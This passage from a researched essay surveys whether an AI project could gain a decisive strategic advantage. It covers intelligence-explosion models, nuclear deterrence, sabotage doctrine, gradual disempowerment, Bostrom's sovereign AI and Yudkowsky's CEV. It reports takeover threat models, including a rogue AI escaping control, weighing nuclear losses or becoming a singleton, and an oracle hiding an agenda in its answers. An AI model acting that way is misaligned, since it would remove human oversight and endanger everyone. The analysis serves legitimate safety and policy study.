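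The German example is open to question. One reader argued that the army of 1939 would have run out of fuel, because the Europe of 1910 could not have supplied enough. Military technology depends on an industrial base, and a project years ahead in software might similarly run short of chips or electricity.

Kokotajlo later found a bigger problem himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021; DSA means "decisive strategic advantage"), he admits that he had confused two measures of a lead, the number of ideas the leader has and the follower lacks, and the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present position. When everyone innovates ten times faster, a leader needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay the same number of years ahead.

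He compares the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind. The table above describes this case. Now suppose that 90 percent of the acceleration comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. The distance still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks greatly. The wind stands for public research, which every project can use.

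Suppose everyone has access to 100 ideas and the leader has 10 more, which puts it 10 percent ahead. If the public stock grows to 1,000 while the leader's secret stock triples to 30, the leader has more secret ideas than before but is only 3 percent ahead. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

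This correction lowers the prospects of a project that depends on public research much more than those of a project that makes most of its own progress. Kokotajlo thought that a single corporation with 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably still get a decisive advantage. He gave no calculation for that figure. He also pointed out that a company need not defeat the United States in a war if it can gain control of the American government through lobbying and other means.

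When a reader asked whether the power to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time, Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and agreed that his model needed improving. The number of publicly known ideas hardly matters if one secret idea is enough for an unstoppable weapon. But if power comes from thousands of small improvements, as Robin Hanson expects, having 3 percent more of them will not let a leader rule others.

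Christiano granted that a major world power could pull ahead in technology and win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up. The dispute narrowed to whether a company could do the same, and how much of its progress a leader could keep to itself. A government has an advantage on both counts because it can tax the rest of the economy to pay for a secret project that sells nothing.

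### Three kinds of explosion

Christiano's argument applies only if progress stays gradual. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguish explosions by what AI can improve. In a software intelligence explosion, AI writes better algorithms and training methods for existing chips. In an AI-technology explosion, it also designs better chips. In a full-stack explosion, it also automates chip production, including the factories.

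Their best argument is that these feedback loops can support one another. If software improvements run out, better chips could keep progress going, and if chip designs reach their limits, more factories could still add computing power. So even if software alone cannot cause an explosion, one could still happen, though not as quickly.

The three types also differ in who would benefit. A software explosion, the fastest type, is also the most likely to lead to a singleton, because it could take place inside one company's data centres and put a small group far ahead before anyone else had time to react. A full-stack explosion would need mines, power stations and specialized machinery from many countries, each of which could bargain for a share of the results or refuse to deliver.

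### Whether ideas run out too soon

Economists' models of research give a precise condition for an explosion. They start from two drawbacks. Twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress, because they duplicate each other's work, and each discovery makes the next one harder to find. In the version that Ord describes, AI does all the research, and A stands for how efficiently it uses its chips. With a fixed number of chips, A grows according to

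dA/dt = k × A^(1 + λ − β)

Here k is a constant, λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help, and β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is larger than β, the exponent is above 1 and growth is hyperbolic. If β is larger, growth is slower than exponential.

To see why, take the invented values λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who together do about 1.74 times as much useful work. The next doubling is about 1.41 times as hard. Because the work grows more than the difficulty, each doubling arrives sooner than the last. With β = 1, each doubling would be twice as hard as the one before, so progress would slow down.

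Thorstad's strongest argument against an explosion is that β is large in practice. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than 40 drugs approved by American regulators. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and the industry kept up the pace only by using vastly more labour and capital. Thorstad argues that replacing the researchers with AI would not help, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

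Thorstad is right that AI would not make the remaining ideas easier to find. But the model already accounts for that, and it can still produce an explosion because AI researchers become more numerous as they become more efficient. The chip industry had no such feedback, since better chips did not multiply its human researchers. Thorstad's figures are therefore good evidence that β is large, but not that it is larger than λ.

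His point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If AI speeds up nine tenths of a process without limit and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Training runs, physical experiments and the construction of power stations could be part of that last tenth. A tenfold speed-up would still be enormous by ordinary standards.

Thorstad also objects that exponential increases in computing power have led at best to linear gains in performance, citing Elo ratings in chess and Go as well as weather prediction. Ord's remarks on Elo weaken the chess and Go examples, since a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of winning, but they don't apply to the weather example.

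The disagreement is partly about how much growth counts as an explosion. Thorstad argues against sustained growth that leaves AI orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. *Rebooting the Singularity* replies to such critics by separating a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, and argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. Weaker growth could also let one project dominate, because a leader needs only enough growth to get past its rivals' defences before they catch up, not centuries of acceleration.

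### How long each cycle takes

Ord's main contribution is to ask how long each round of the AI feedback loop takes, which he calls the generation time. Equations like the one above treat improvement as continuous, but a real project has to design, train and deploy a system before that system can help with its successor.

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example of how the loop could speed up. Suppose AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. If this pattern continued, they would make infinitely many doublings within four years.

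Ord proves that a curve of this kind can reach infinity only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If a generation can never take less than a week, a year contains at most 52 of them. Each adds a finite amount, so the year's total is finite, however large the individual steps. He thinks a minimum generation time is very likely. Some loops take seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software that directs its own work, but they improve only a small part of the system. Improving the methods used in the main stage of training takes months, and developing a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

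He therefore thinks an explosion might go through several phases. Growth would begin at the rate human researchers can sustain, accelerate as AI took over their work, and settle at a much faster exponential rate once the cycles could not get any shorter. It would eventually level off near some ceiling.

A lead of months could be worrying even if progress doesn't go to infinity. Ord notes that if AI made progress ten times faster, with no further acceleration, the world would go through a decade of progress every year. A three-month lead would then equal two and a half years of progress at the old speed. He also expects AI that improves itself to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all race more likely.

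If both projects are on the same curve and the leader levels off at the ceiling, a follower three months behind reaches the same level three months later. The leader's advantage might be 90-fold in the middle of the takeoff and close to nothing at the end. The leader would then hold power for only months, and would become a singleton only if it used that time to stop the follower. If projects can get stuck at different levels, which Ord considers possible, the advantage could last much longer.

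### What researchers expect and what they can measure

AI researchers have been divided on whether an intelligence explosion will happen. Surveys since 2016 have asked them about the argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median respondent put the chance that this argument is broadly correct at between 41 and 60 percent, and the answers had hardly changed between surveys.

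When AI will reach human level is a separate question from how fast takeoff will be, because a late takeoff could still be fast. In a survey that Nick Bostrom and Vincent Müller published in 2016, the median expert gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050. In March 2025, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, writing for Forethought, saw a serious chance of AI far smarter than humans within a decade. They expected that once AI could replace human researchers, it would compress decades of technological development into years or months.

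AI has begun to contribute to its own development. Ord's examples include finding a more efficient way to multiply matrices (the main calculation inside a neural network), helping to write the code for new AI systems, and running experiments to improve them. He reports that leading companies increasingly talk about having AI do more of the work of building its successor. Whether this leads to an intelligence explosion depends on how much each round of improvement speeds up the next, which these examples do not show.

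The evaluation group METR measures AI progress by time horizon, the length of the computer tasks an AI can complete. This widely used measure has grown exponentially or perhaps faster, which partly meets Thorstad's demand for a performance measure that rises exponentially. But Ord warns that an infinite time horizon would only mean perfect reliability on one kind of task. An AI could achieve it and still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

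Even a good measure could mislead people about future growth. If an AI's capability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, many would conclude that it was heading for infinity. Ord shows that the same pattern, continued indefinitely, never reaches infinity in a finite time. Past growth cannot rule out an explosion either, because slow growth may precede much faster growth. He suggests requiring the leading developers to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. A steady fall in these times would show that the loop was speeding up, and comparing them across developers would help show how much a lead of a few months was worth.

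## What could stop a leader from dominating

A project far ahead of its rivals might still face nuclear weapons, spies, slow factories and sabotage. Each is an obstacle at a different step between winning an AI race and ruling the world, and some would restrain a government much more effectively than they would a rogue AI.

### Nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons could stop a leader from using its power against its rivals. A country that can destroy several of the leader's cities is dangerous to attack, however good the leader's drones are. To deter an attack, the country needs a secure second strike, meaning enough weapons to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

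In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a Perry World House volume published by RAND, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to end countries' vulnerability to nuclear retaliation. He means his argument to cover superintelligence as well as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He points to North Korea, which has 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless another one protected it. Today the United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea but still cannot invade it or make it give up its weapons.

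Fearon compares war before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win this auction if it cares more about the outcome. If he is right, one well-armed holdout could prevent a leader from becoming a singleton.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways a country could protect itself from a rival's second strike. It could destroy the rival's whole arsenal at once, disable the communications that carry launch orders, or build missile defences good enough to remove the threat of retaliation.

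Submarines are the hardest part of an arsenal to destroy. Lalwani's co-author Sam Winter-Levy explained that a search would have to cover tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker would have to sink every submarine at nearly the same moment.

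*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) sketches how a country with a large AI lead might locate a rival's nuclear forces. Radar satellites would look for the faint wakes that moving submarines leave on the surface. Laser satellites could detect even stationary submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones would then follow them. The same radar satellites could find the truck-mounted missile launchers that Russia and China use.

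Fearon expects the other side to respond at every step. Even without AGI, it could surround its submarines with decoys or keep them in a large lake such as Lake Baikal, out of reach of enemy navies. It could also defeat a missile shield with warheads that change course at random, or avoid the shield by smuggling bombs into the attacker's cities. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences.

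Nobody could rehearse a disarming strike either. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work together the first time, and Fearon doubts that any AI could reliably estimate the chance that they would. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a formula that shows why the odds matter so much. A first strike is worth attempting only if the value of winning is greater than

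V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is a fixed cost. Take the invented values I = 10 and D = 1,000. If the strike has a 50 percent chance of success, winning has to be worth at least 1,020. At 90 percent, that minimum falls to about 122. But if retaliation would do 100 times as much damage, the attacker needs a 99 percent chance of success to bring the minimum back down to about 1,020.

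The same paper argues that this logic fails in an AGI race, because whoever gets aligned AGI first will dominate the loser in every domain and leave it no way to retaliate. That assumes the winner could prevent retaliation, which Fearon disputes, since the loser would still have its submarines.

A better answer to Fearon is that countermeasures may come too late. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), the United States began building the first of its newest class of missile submarines in 2020 and should finish it in 2031, and even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. Discussing conventional missiles, Fearon agrees that such delays could matter. If AI compressed ten years of weapons research into one, a rival might not have time to adapt.

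In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so a country can't afford to shield itself against a large arsenal. Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper for the leading country by the mid-2030s. He then imagines its interceptors costing $100,000 each while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, which would take a hundredfold fall in price. The tenfold fall he forecasts would only bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile.

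A real shield could also need far more than one interceptor per missile. Interceptors in orbit have to cover every possible launch site at once, so reliably stopping a single North Korean missile would take more than 1,600 of them, according to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, imagines robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. That might be enough, but it would require an industrial explosion as well as an intelligence explosion.

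Nuclear deterrence has limits even if every arsenal survives. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) points out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because a threat to use them there would not have been credible. A country with far better AI could win wars over third countries while its nuclear rivals protected only their own territory. It would then be a very powerful hegemon, but not a singleton.

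The LessWrong post predicts that deterrence would mainly buy time. China could probably use that time well, since it has its own AI industry and could keep improving its arsenal. Russia has many warheads but almost no ability to compete in AI, so the post predicts that its economy will become obsolete, leaving the state vulnerable to collapse, as the Soviet Union was. North Korea is a counterexample because it has survived decades of poverty, although it depends on China for coal and food.

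Fearon's argument is much weaker against an AI acting for itself, and he says he has no considered view on that threat. A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that an AI could restore lost copies from backups, so it might accept losing 99 percent of its own side if its enemy lost everything. Unlike a government, which cares about its cities, a rogue AI might care only about a few hidden data centres. But nuclear war could still destroy an AI that attacked before it could survive without human technicians and power stations.

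### Theft and copying

Even a large lead might not last if a rival can steal the AI. A trained model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights, and a thief who copies the file gets the model without paying to train it.

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, wrote in the Perry World House volume that leading AI companies were years away from reliably stopping sophisticated government hackers. He therefore expected other countries to stay close behind the United States, held back mainly by a shortage of computing power. In the same volume, Karl Mueller suggested that China might be content to let the Americans build AGI first, steal the results and put them to better use.

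Stealing the leader's model would help rivals less in a fast takeoff, because the stolen model would soon be out of date. A thief would have to keep stealing while the leader's AI improved the leader's defences. The thief would also need enough chips to run the model, so theft is more likely to divide power between a few rich states than to spread it widely. A thief with more chips than the leader, or one that spent less time on safety, could take the lead.

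### Factories, chips and testing

Manufacturing could also slow a leader down. Fearon imagines an AI with a brilliant design for drone swarms. Somebody still has to build the factories and organize production, and then an army has to learn to use the drones. Each stage involves thousands of small decisions that people disagree about and that depend on information the AI may not have.

The leader might also need other countries' help. According to Brundage, American chip designers such as Nvidia depend on manufacturers in Taiwan and South Korea and on machines from the Netherlands. A leader that frightened its allies could run short of chips when it needed more.

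These delays matter most when rivals can see what the leader is building. A project might improve its software in secret, but it could not hide thousands of interceptors in orbit. The Trump administration estimated that Golden Dome, its planned missile shield, would take three years to build, which the LessWrong post calls generous. In that time, a rival could build more warheads or sabotage the shield.

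Pimpale replies that much of the work behind military hardware is intellectual, so AI could do it even without better robots. At two American rocket companies, research and development makes up 28 to 48 percent of spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 percent. Even if AI made all of this free, production would keep rockets at between a third and a half of their current cost. A tenfold saving would therefore also require much cheaper production.

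Pimpale expects some of that. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference pays for research and testing. AI could do the research, but someone still has to test the device physically by shaking it on a stand.

Physical bottlenecks slow everyone, including a rival that needs new submarines to restore its second-strike capability, so they are more likely to delay a takeover than prevent it. A delay of several years could still stop the leader if the followers reached superintelligence in that time.

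### Sabotage before the race ends

Rivals could also prevent the leader from building superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

They start from the position of a country watching a rival try to build superintelligence. If the rival loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it may be able to dictate terms to everyone else. The watching country has a reason to stop the project in both cases, and it can choose from increasingly severe measures:

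1. Spies find out what the project is doing.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly damage its training runs or chips, so that the finished AI disappoints. The model here is Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the cooling of data centres or nearby power plants.
4. Missiles hit the data centres.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

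If every government knows that its rivals can and will sabotage a bid for dominance, none should expect to finish one, so none should start. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this is already the default among the AI powers, because sabotage is easier than defence. Burying data centres would make construction take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal employees could still sabotage them.

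MAIM would need maintenance, much as nuclear deterrence did. Governments would have to agree on what the list above means, so that nobody mistook a cyberattack for the start of a war. They should also build large data centres far from cities and let rivals inspect them, perhaps using AI inspectors that reveal only whether a site follows the rules. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades, but they hope it will give governments a reason to agree on verification.

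The analogy with nuclear deterrence has a serious weakness. A submarine can retaliate after an attack, but a saboteur has to act before the rival's AI is strong enough to resist. Pimpale notes that sabotage is only useful early, because a rival with a large enough lead already has very capable AIs. By then, the rival could have copied them to other sites.

Acting early requires good intelligence. Brundage doubts that outsiders could tell from visible signs whether a data centre was doing civilian or military work, and a country can also use computers on another country's territory. A software explosion inside existing data centres would be especially hard to spot. The saboteurs would also have to believe in the threat. IAPS examines the premise that China expects to lose its great-power status or its Communist government if the United States alone has superintelligence. A government that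 did not expect such losses would have much less reason to risk a war.

It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. AI improves in many small steps, and a data centre that trains a dangerous model may also serve millions of ordinary customers. Governments will constantly sabotage each other's commercial AI if the threshold is too low, and may act too late if it is too high. Hendrycks and colleagues say that setting these thresholds is a problem with no purely technical solution.

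China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so an attack on a data centre could start a nuclear war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a rival's apparently harmless activity. They think war would be more likely if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way, and that a government might then take the kind of risk the United States took in the Cuban missile crisis.

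Covert sabotage seems quite likely, because some of it takes few resources and the attacker can deny it. It seems much less likely to stop a determined project at the decisive moment. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is therefore a stronger argument that a race would be slow and dangerous than that nobody could win it.

### Three dangers of a race

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence would be dangerous even if no country could be sure of dominating the others. They warn that a country may lose the race or provoke a war, as in other arms races, and that people may lose control of the AI.

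Scholars of international relations call the present system "anarchy", meaning that no authority stands above the states. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a decisive advantage through superintelligence "could take international relations from anarchy to hierarchy". The state at the top would then be a singleton. If the AI escaped human control, it could end up at the top and be the singleton instead.

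The paper does not predict that the winner would rule. It cites Fearon's doubts and the view that espionage would make any lead short-lived. It concludes that the effect of superintelligence on international relations is very hard to predict. Its case against racing depends only on the weaker claim that governments may believe the winner would rule.

That belief could start a war by itself. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, describes how nuclear powers that fear for their arsenals would move closer to hair-trigger alert and have to take more ambiguous warnings seriously. The belief could also lead a developer to cut safety work. Developers' care over alignment, one of the obstacles to an AI takeover, would then weaken just as AI became more capable.

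Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, because they do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They want governments to share methods for aligning AI, as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Sharing such methods would make a rogue AI less likely, but it would not restrain a government whose AI obeyed it perfectly.

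### A world with several powers

If these obstacles hold, the outcome could be multipolar, with several powers or AI systems persisting and none able to dominate the rest. In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes what such a world might be like, and his account is not very reassuring.

He compares human workers to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and about 2 million by the early 1950s, because tractors and cars did their work more cheaply. If AI could do almost every job for less than it costs to feed a person, wages could fall below what people need to live on. People who owned shares or land might become very rich, since the economy would be growing fast, but everyone else would depend on them or on the state.

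In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposes a less alarming way for many AI systems to coexist. He argues that people could get superintelligent abilities from many AI services, each of which does a bounded task with limited time and resources. One might design a chip, another test the design, and a third look for security flaws. The services could also develop better services, so AI research could speed up enormously without any single system having goals of its own or a reason to seek power.

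Drexler shows that superintelligence does not have to be one agent and could instead be a collection of bounded services, and many AI products fit that description. But companies also want AI that can manage a long project without supervision, because it saves them the work of dividing the project into tasks. Rendall and colleagues note that coding agents already have a crucial role in AI engineering. Bounded services also do little to stop a human ruler. A government that owned the best services for designing weapons, finding submarines and running factories could combine them and give the orders itself.

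Bostrom thinks a multipolar world could form at first and still turn into a singleton later. A further breakthrough might give one power a larger lead than anyone had during the first transition. For example, if uploaded human minds ran the world, they might later invent a much more capable artificial mind.

Large groups of identical AIs could also make conquest or expansion easier. Human organizations become harder to manage as they grow, partly because their members have interests of their own. Copies of one AI that shared a goal would not need to bribe or supervise each other in the same way. Such a group, which Bostrom calls a superorganism, might keep growing beyond the size at which a company or an empire becomes unwieldy. The remaining powers might also merge peacefully by treaty.

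A multipolar world may only delay a singleton, because a singleton might never fall once it had formed. This argument weakens if technology eventually levels off. Rivals could then catch up with the leader, and each might learn to defend itself against every weapon that remained possible. The most dangerous time would be the period of rapid change, when one new weapon could upset the balance before anyone could defend against it. A multipolar world that survived that period might last for a very long time.

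### Losing control without a ruler

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future through ordinary competition, even if no country, company or AI ever took over. This could happen without a sudden jump in AI capability and without AIs conspiring to seize power.

They begin by explaining why economies and governments serve people at all. Voting and consumer choice are part of the reason, but they think the need for human work may matter more. Wages make up about 60 percent of the American economy's income, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of its output. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. If AI replaced the workers, companies might increasingly produce for other companies and their machines.

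Governments also need people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and even a dictator needs police who will follow orders. A state that lived off taxes on AI companies and used AI for its police and army could safely ignore its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to those that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to the public. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth, but its government still needs Norwegians as officials, police and soldiers.

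Each change would make the next one harder to resist. Companies that profited from replacing people could spend the money lobbying against limits on AI, while AI-made news and entertainment shaped what voters wanted. A firm that kept people in charge would lose customers to one that didn't, and a cautious country would fall behind its rivals. In the milder version, people would become richer but no longer have much say. In the worse one, AI systems would outbid them for land and energy until they could not meet their basic needs.

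*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios of this kind, which it says share the assumption that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. This assumption may not hold, because mass unemployment could cause a revolt or a collapse in spending long before people became powerless. While voters still had power, they could also tax AI companies and give everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply in effect that economic pressure would erode such measures, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

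Even if every AI were aligned and did exactly what its owner asked, competition could still force the owners to hand over more decisions to them. A good singleton might be able to end that competition, which would be much harder in a world of many powers.

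## AI that rules on its own judgement: sovereigns and coherent extrapolated volition

If an AI project overcame all of these obstacles, the outcome would depend on its AI's goals and on whether anyone could still control it. A company or leader that the AI obeyed would be in charge, but the AI itself would be in charge if it acted on its own judgement, either because its makers wanted this or because they had lost control of it.

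The best-known proposal for makers who do want to hand over power is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). The AI would act on the wishes that people would share if they knew more and had thought further.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Bostrom divides advanced AI systems into four kinds. *Superintelligence 15*, an instalment of KatjaGrace's reading group, summarises his account. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and waits for the next one. A sovereign has what *Superintelligence* calls an "open-ended mandate to operate in the world" and may pursue very long-range objectives without further orders. A tool, as EA Forum defines it, is an AI that doesn't resemble an agent at all.

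If a health minister wanted to end a pandemic, an oracle would describe a vaccine, explain how to make it and recommend whom to vaccinate first, and the minister could take or ignore the advice. A genie would order the materials, run the factories, deliver the doses and then stop. A sovereign with a mandate to protect human health might not need the minister. It could notice the outbreak before anyone else, contain it, and then spend fifty years closing risky laboratories and redesigning livestock farms, because ending this pandemic would be only part of its job. With tools, the minister's scientists would do the work themselves, using one program to predict mutations and another to design proteins.

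Each of these could go wrong. An oracle could shape its answers to serve a hidden agenda, so Bostrom suggests asking several oracles with different code and comparing their answers. A genie that followed its orders literally could end the pandemic by killing everyone infected. Even a tool, which looks safer, can find dangerous solutions if its search process is powerful, according to SuperSummary's *Plot Summary* of Bostrom's book. If scientists asked for the policy that led to the fewest infections, the top result might be to lock everybody indoors permanently.

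Yudkowsky doubted that an oracle could work without goals. To answer a hard question, an oracle has to decide what to find out, which lines of thought to follow and how to improve itself, and it needs a goal to make those decisions. An attempt to build an oracle might therefore produce something closer to a sovereign.

The four kinds also differ less in power than they seem to, because each can more or less imitate the others. A government could turn an oracle into a sovereign by repeatedly asking it what to do next and always obeying. The oracle is also not clearly the safest kind. Clay Farris Naff, a science writer who joined the reading group's discussion, pointed out that an aggressive narcissist might end up in charge of an oracle or a genie. He saw this as a reason to give an AI some autonomy, such as the ability to refuse a genocidal command.

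Competition could also favour sovereigns. Checking in with its owner once a day would slow an AI down very little. But if the owner has to understand every decision before the AI can go on, the AI may be far too slow to compete with one that decides for itself.

### When a sovereign is a singleton

An AI that did an office job on its own initiative would be a sovereign in Bostrom's sense, even if it ruled nobody. One reader of *Superintelligence 15* suggested that self-driving cars and automated trading systems are early examples. A sovereign becomes a singleton only when nobody can stop it and it can control the major features of the world, such as borders and taxes. Two rival sovereigns of equal strength would be a multipolar outcome.

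A singleton can also depend on an AI that isn't a sovereign. If the most powerful AI on Earth were a genie, the person who gave it commands would be the ruler.

Governments and technology companies use "sovereign AI" in an unrelated sense, to mean data centres, models and data that a country develops itself to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. A ministry's chatbot that runs entirely on domestic chips could still be a tool in Bostrom's sense.

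### What CEV would extrapolate

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred's decision is to ask for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's "volition" is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

CEV applies this to everyone. The AI would model people's minds in as much detail as it needed, and predict what they would want after four changes:

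1. They know more. Fred learns which box holds the diamond.
2. They think faster, or better. Someone with an elaborate plan for getting a banana sees a much simpler one.
3. They are more the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and tells himself that Steve is dangerous, but really he just hates him. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified by the plan, so his volition does not include it.
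4. They have grown up further together. People change their minds by talking to each other, so the AI has to predict their conversations as well as their private thoughts.

People would also have a say in which of their desires the AI should extrapolate. For example, Fred might not want his hatred of Steve to count.

Yudkowsky uses three measures of how much to trust a prediction of somebody's volition. "Spread" is how unpredictable the volition is. "Muddle" is how much it contradicts itself, as when a person will complain whether or not they get a banana. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. They would immediately accept a short-distance volition if they heard it, but would find a long-distance one incomprehensible.

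Coherence means strong agreement between many people's volitions, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. It differs from a majority vote because a strong, clear wish of 10 percent of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled wish of 60 percent. Where wishes conflict without a coherent result, the AI should not choose between them. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the AI should act only on the coherent parts and keep satisfactory options open elsewhere.

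He also wanted it to be easier for people's future selves to forbid something than to demand it. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our distant descendants will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive today could understand. The AI should not make people eat cheesecake because of this, but it probably should stop them from destroying all the cheesecakes.

### An example with three people

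Suppose three people disagree about a vaccine against a new virus. Marta wants to make it compulsory. Yusuf wants to ban it because he has heard it causes infertility. Lin cares mostly about punishing the neighbours who infected her father.

The AI first predicts what they would think if they knew more. Yusuf learns that the vaccine does not cause infertility, so he no longer wants it banned and wants a dose himself. Marta learns that a voluntary programme would reach enough people to stop the virus, which was her only reason for wanting to make vaccination compulsory. Lin learns that her neighbours didn't know they were ill. She is still angry, but she has long wished she were less vengeful, and a less vengeful Lin wouldn't want to punish them. All three now want the virus gone and the vaccine available to anyone who asks for it, so the AI acts on that.

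They still disagree about whether to keep the last samples of the virus in a laboratory. Marta and Yusuf mildly prefer to keep them for research, while Lin strongly wants to destroy them. Marta and Yusuf would win a vote, but under CEV, Lin's strong wish might cancel their two weak ones, and the AI would then leave the three of them to settle the question.

This example is easy because most of the original quarrel rests on factual mistakes and an emotion that Lin regrets. If Marta still believed, after a century of reflection, that the state had a right to vaccinate people by force, more knowledge would not end her dispute with Yusuf.

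### A starting process

Yudkowsky calls CEV an "initial dynamic", the process that runs first. Its purpose, he writes, is "not to be the solution, but to ask what solution we want". Once the AI had approximated humanity's volition well enough, that volition could replace the whole system with another AI, a legislature or a constitution, or shut it down.

This is why he wanted to extrapolate humanity as a whole instead of giving each person an AI that served their own volition. A collective process could decide to give everyone such an AI. But if the programmers started with separate AIs, they would have to fix the rules for how the AIs interacted, and nobody could change those rules later. They would also have to define what an individual is. A six-month-old baby has no wish to become an adult, so an AI that served only the baby's volition might turn the baby into something that never grew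 up.

He guessed that CEV would provide emergency help and give humanity time to grow up. It might set a few background rules, simple enough for anyone to learn, and leave people to run their own lives. As people became wiser, their actual decisions would come closer to their volitions, until they could make decisions by voting.

Yudkowsky changed his mind about some of this within the 2004 paper. He first required the AI to balance people's wishes against each other, as in a political compromise. He then worried that this rule would be very hard to abolish if people had to compromise about abolishing it. He moved his rules about coherence and influence out of the core design, to be used only if they did not stop people from replacing the system.

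Yudkowsky also denied that CEV would put an AI in charge of humanity. In a 2004 mailing-list message, he wrote that if the AI worked, the collective volition itself would be making the decisions, rather than being something external that an independent AI tried to satisfy.

An AI carrying out coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would still be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, because while it ran, one system would decide what happened and people who disagreed could not overrule it. Its rule would be temporary only if the extrapolated wishes favoured that, and they might not. Yudkowsky guessed that its successor would contain a bill of rights. This might bind every later system for ever, even if people changed their minds, which would be a lock-in, though perhaps a welcome one.

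### Why Bostrom favours it

Bostrom adopts several of Yudkowsky's reasons for CEV, including that it allows for moral growth. If the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence and given it their own values, it might still be promoting glorious death in battle. People today may also be wrong about things that seem obvious to them. Under CEV, the AI would predict how our moral beliefs would develop in good conditions. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom hopes that these beliefs would be "purged of their current defects and limitations".

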